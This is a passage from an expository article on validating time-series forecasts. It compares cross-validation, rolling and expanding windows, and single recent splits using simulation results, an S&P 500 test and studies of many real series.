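The figures in the simulation table roughly match the second boundary. Compared with the stationary series, a 10% fall adds about 3.1 to the squared miss of the last 10% and about 4.4 to that of the expanding scheme scored on all later data. A 20% fall should add about four times as much, so both totals should be between 21 and 22.

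These boundaries come from one model and one series length. When the model predicted only whether the series would go up or down, the first boundary moved to about 15%. With the fall fixed at 10%, cross-validation, especially the blocked kind, gave the best estimates for series shorter than about 2,000 observations. For the longest series, of up to 50,000 observations, testing on the last 10% of the data was best because it still supplied plenty of tests.

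In that experiment, the total change was the same for every series length, but a longer history usually contains more change. A forecaster who extends the record from three years to ten gets more tests, but the added tests use older data and may be misleading.

### Cycles, shifting levels and volatility

If the coefficients follow a cycle, tests on old data become useful again. In the last column of the simulation table, both kinds of cross-validation do better than the time-ordered schemes, and testing on the last 10% does worst. Tests from the whole record average over much of the cycle, while the last 10% may cover only one phase. All the misses are still much larger than for stationary series, because the hidden data may also come from an atypical phase.

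Jumps in the mean affected shuffled cross-validation most. Its squared miss was 260, compared with 113 for the blocked version, 111 for the rolling window and 109 for the last 10%. But some of this gap probably comes from the error measure, which divides the squared error by the variance of the outcomes in the test set.

Suppose forecasts always have a squared error of 0.5, and outcomes vary with variance 1 around a level that is two units higher in the second half of the data. A shuffled fold contains outcomes from both levels, so their variance is 2 and the unexplained share is 0.5/2 = 0.25. A block from either half has a variance of 1, so the unexplained share is 0.5/1 = 0.5, even though the MSFE is 0.5 under both schemes.

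The error measure has an even larger effect when volatility changes. In one of Schnaubelt's processes, the noise variance falls steadily to 1% of its starting value. Blocked cross-validation has the lowest squared miss, at 3.7, and testing on the last 10% of the series has the highest, at 11.1. Dividing the error by the variance removes most of the effect of the falling noise, so testing on older data does little harm.

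A forecaster who needs the error in units of sales would reach the opposite conclusion. The average noise variance is about 16 times as high in the whole estimation data as in the hidden data, 5.6 times as high in the rolling window's test blocks, and 1.85 times as high in the last 10%. The MSFE from shuffled cross-validation would therefore be about 16 times too large.

### A test on US shares

Schnaubelt also tested the schemes on shares in the S&P 500 index from 1990 to 2015. Each of 1,000 samples covered 250 randomly chosen companies over 1,000 consecutive trading days, and the preceding 240 days supplied the first predictors. The models used past returns to predict whether a share would beat that day's median return. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each scheme's estimate of the misclassification rate, in percentage points.

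| Scheme | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Rolling window | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Expanding window | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Expanding, all later data | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Single split, last 30% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Single split, last 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |

These errors are small in absolute terms, but models for this task typically reach only about 54% accuracy, about 4 points above the 50% expected from guessing. On average, shuffled cross-validation overstated the random forest's accuracy by 0.89 points, more than a fifth of that gap.

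The evidence is weaker than the count of 1,000 samples implies, because each sample covers about five years and the whole period contains only about five that don't overlap. The results support time-ordered tests for this market and these decades, but they can't show which of the schemes near the top of the ranking is better.

### Series from many fields

Cerqueira and colleagues also compared their eleven schemes on 62 real series, most of them hourly, half-hourly or daily. They used a statistical test to class half the series as stationary and half as non-stationary. They estimated the error from the first 70% of each series and used the last 30% as the hidden part. The model was Cubist, which combines rules with linear regressions. Two other models led to similar conclusions.

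For the non-stationary series, a single split and repeated holdout had the best average ranks, and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst schemes. Repeated holdout chooses ten origins at random and, at each one, trains on the preceding 60% of the estimation data and tests on the following 10%. For the stationary series, shuffled cross-validation ranked first and repeated holdout second.

The 2020 journal version extends the comparison to 174 series, 77 of them non-stationary. Repeated holdout again did best on the non-stationary series, but blocked cross-validation came second, ahead of the single split. On the stationary series, blocked cross-validation was now best, and shuffled cross-validation, which had previously ranked first, was among the worst.

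The direction of the estimation errors also changed between the versions. In 2019, estimates from cross-validation were usually too low, and those from time-ordered schemes were too high. In 2020, estimates from most schemes, including blocked cross-validation, were too high. The exceptions were the shuffled schemes and the time-ordered tests that refitted the model after every observation.

Constant refitting during cross-validation may produce error estimates that are too low for the final model. The researchers fitted that model once and used it for the whole held-out part of the series, and a model that is not refitted gets worse as the series drifts.

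In *A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, an earlier version of the study, Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues tested ten schemes on 53 real series. The time-ordered schemes ranked better, but not significantly. Thirty of the series came from only three sources: aerospace shares, air quality in one Italian city and a set of share indices. Series from the same source often change together, so these 53 may provide much less evidence than 53 independent series would.

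Average ranks also don't show how much the schemes differ. A scheme can rank first on most series by a small margin and be far off on the rest.

Hewamalage and colleagues criticise the 2020 study for using machine-learning models without addressing trends, so the comparison may partly show which scheme best estimates the error of an unsuitable model. Cross-validation may become valid again if differencing or another transformation makes a series stationary. The criticism is weaker for the 2019 version, which differenced series that failed a KPSS test. Time-ordered schemes still did better there on the non-stationary series, probably because differencing does not remove changes in variance or in the coefficients.

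The 2020 study found that sample size had little effect, which seems to conflict with the simulations. The researchers shortened 90 series to 1,000 observations and increased the estimation data from 100 to 900 observations. The ranking of the schemes stayed roughly the same throughout. But in the simulations, the ranking changed at around 2,000 observations, so the series in this experiment may have been too short to show the change.

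### Why fixed windows did not beat expanding ones

The rolling window has no general advantage over the expanding one in any of these experiments. In the simulation table, their squared misses differ by at most about 3%. In the study of 53 series, the versions that moved forward one observation at a time were also close. With a neural network, the median miss in root-mean-square error was 0.005 for both.

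In the simulations, the change was too slow for the choice of training window to matter much. In the example where φ falls from 0.80 to 0.72, φ at the centre of the training data exceeds its value in the test block by 0.015 with the rolling window and by at most 0.032 with the expanding one. The larger gap adds about 0.001 to the unexplained share. Both windows also contain thousands of observations, which is plenty for a regression with five predictors.

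Random forests need more data, so window length affected them more. For the stationary series, the squared miss was 6.7 with the rolling window and 4.9 with the expanding one. When the coefficients shrank by 10%, the rolling window had the lowest miss of all eight schemes, at 7.0 compared with 7.9 for the expanding window. Two errors may have partly cancelled here, since training on fewer observations raises the estimated error, while testing in a more predictable period lowers it.

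In the study of 174 series, expanding blocks did better than rolling blocks. In a series of 1,000 observations, each rolling block trained on only 70, and the researchers compared its estimate with the error of a model trained on 700. Repeated holdout, the best scheme for non-stationary series, is also a rolling-window test because it trains on a window of fixed length. Its origins are random, and its window would be longer here, at 420 observations. Its tests also fall later on average, around observation 560 instead of 385 for rolling blocks.

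These studies all fitted the final model on the full estimation data, which gives the expanding window an advantage in training length. If a forecaster will deploy a model fitted on only the latest w observations, the expanding-window test can be too optimistic, as in the earlier regression with 20 predictors.

When the series drifts, the expanding test can be too pessimistic instead. For the drifting mean with σ² = 1 and q = 0.01, an expanding test that forecasts one step ahead at every origin from observation 17 to 499 has an expected average squared error of 1.87. A forecaster who deploys a 17-observation window will have an MSFE of 1.12. To find out how well rolling-window tests work for such forecasters, researchers would have to fit the final model on the latest w observations and use the same refitting schedule in the test as in deployment.

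Hewamalage and colleagues cite one experiment in which sliding windows performed best. *Experimenting with prequential variations for data stream learning evaluation* (Hidalgo, Maciel and Barros, 2019) compared three ways of testing classifiers on data streams, where observations arrive continuously and the process may change. Classifiers predict categories, so the result may not carry over to forecasts of numerical series.

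Hidalgo and colleagues may also have used the window to measure accuracy rather than to select training data. They describe their variants as strategies for updating the model, but their aim was to see which one measured accuracy best. *On Evaluating Stream Learning Algorithms* (Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, 2013) uses a sliding window to calculate the error from recent predictions only. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time for 1,000 observations and 70% of the time for the next 200. Its overall accuracy is 86.7%, but a window over the latest 100 predictions gives the current 70%, whatever data the classifier trained on. If Hidalgo and colleagues did the same, their result supports giving less weight to old test results, not training on a fixed number of observations.

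### Estimating the error and choosing a model

*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) points out that studies of this kind measure how accurately a scheme estimates a model's error, but not how well it picks the best model.

Schnaubelt suggests judging schemes for model selection by the variance of their misses instead of the total squared miss, because a bias shared by all models does not change their ranking. When the coefficients shrink by 10%, the variance is 6.2 for the expanding window, 6.3 for the rolling window, 8.8 for shuffled cross-validation and 11.2 for the last 10%. By this standard, the last 10% is the worst choice for selection, although it has the smallest bias. But variance is only a rough guide, because noise that affects every model alike largely cancels in a comparison.

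The biases in the S&P 500 data are more informative because they show how much each scheme favours one model over the other. Shuffled cross-validation understated the error by 0.50 points for logistic regression and 0.89 for the random forest. This gave the random forest a false advantage of 0.39 points, enough to reverse a close comparison. With the rolling window, the biases were 0.188 and 0.193 points, a difference of less than 0.01. The expanding window favoured the random forest by about 0.03 points. When choosing between these two models, keeping the time order mattered much more than fixing the window length.

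### The case for a single recent split

When the process changes, a single split at the end of the series has the advantage of testing on recent data. If the test period is short, the evaluated model also trains on nearly as much data as the final one. A single split needs only one fit, and Cerqueira and colleagues note that users of very large datasets usually rely on it.

The length of the test part matters more than it would for a stationary series. Suppose the expected squared error rises by b per observation, and the individual squared errors are independent with variance v. The average over the last N observations lags about N/2 steps behind the present, so its squared bias is about b²N²/4 and its noise variance is v/N. The sum is lowest at

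N = (2v/b²)^(1/3).

For normally distributed errors with an MSFE near 1, v is about 2. If the MSFE rises by 0.001 a day, the best test length is about 159 days:

| Days tested | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 159 | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | −0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

If the MSFE rises ten times more slowly, the best length grows to about 740 days. A fixed rule such as "use the last 10%" can therefore give a length that is far too short for one series and too long for another.

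A rolling-window test can be just as recent as a single split if the forecaster runs it over the last 159 days, moving the origin forward and refitting the model as often as in real use. Refitting keeps the model from going out of date over the whole test period, as it does in a single split. None of Schnaubelt's eight schemes combines such recent tests with refitting. He spread his rolling-window tests over the last 60% of the estimation data, and his most recent tests used a model that he fitted only once.

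Even with a moving origin, a short test period covers few kinds of conditions. The shop's last 159 days may miss the Christmas season, and a single unusual month would make up about a fifth of the results. If the errors depend on the season, the forecaster needs at least a full year of tests, even if the older tests add some bias.
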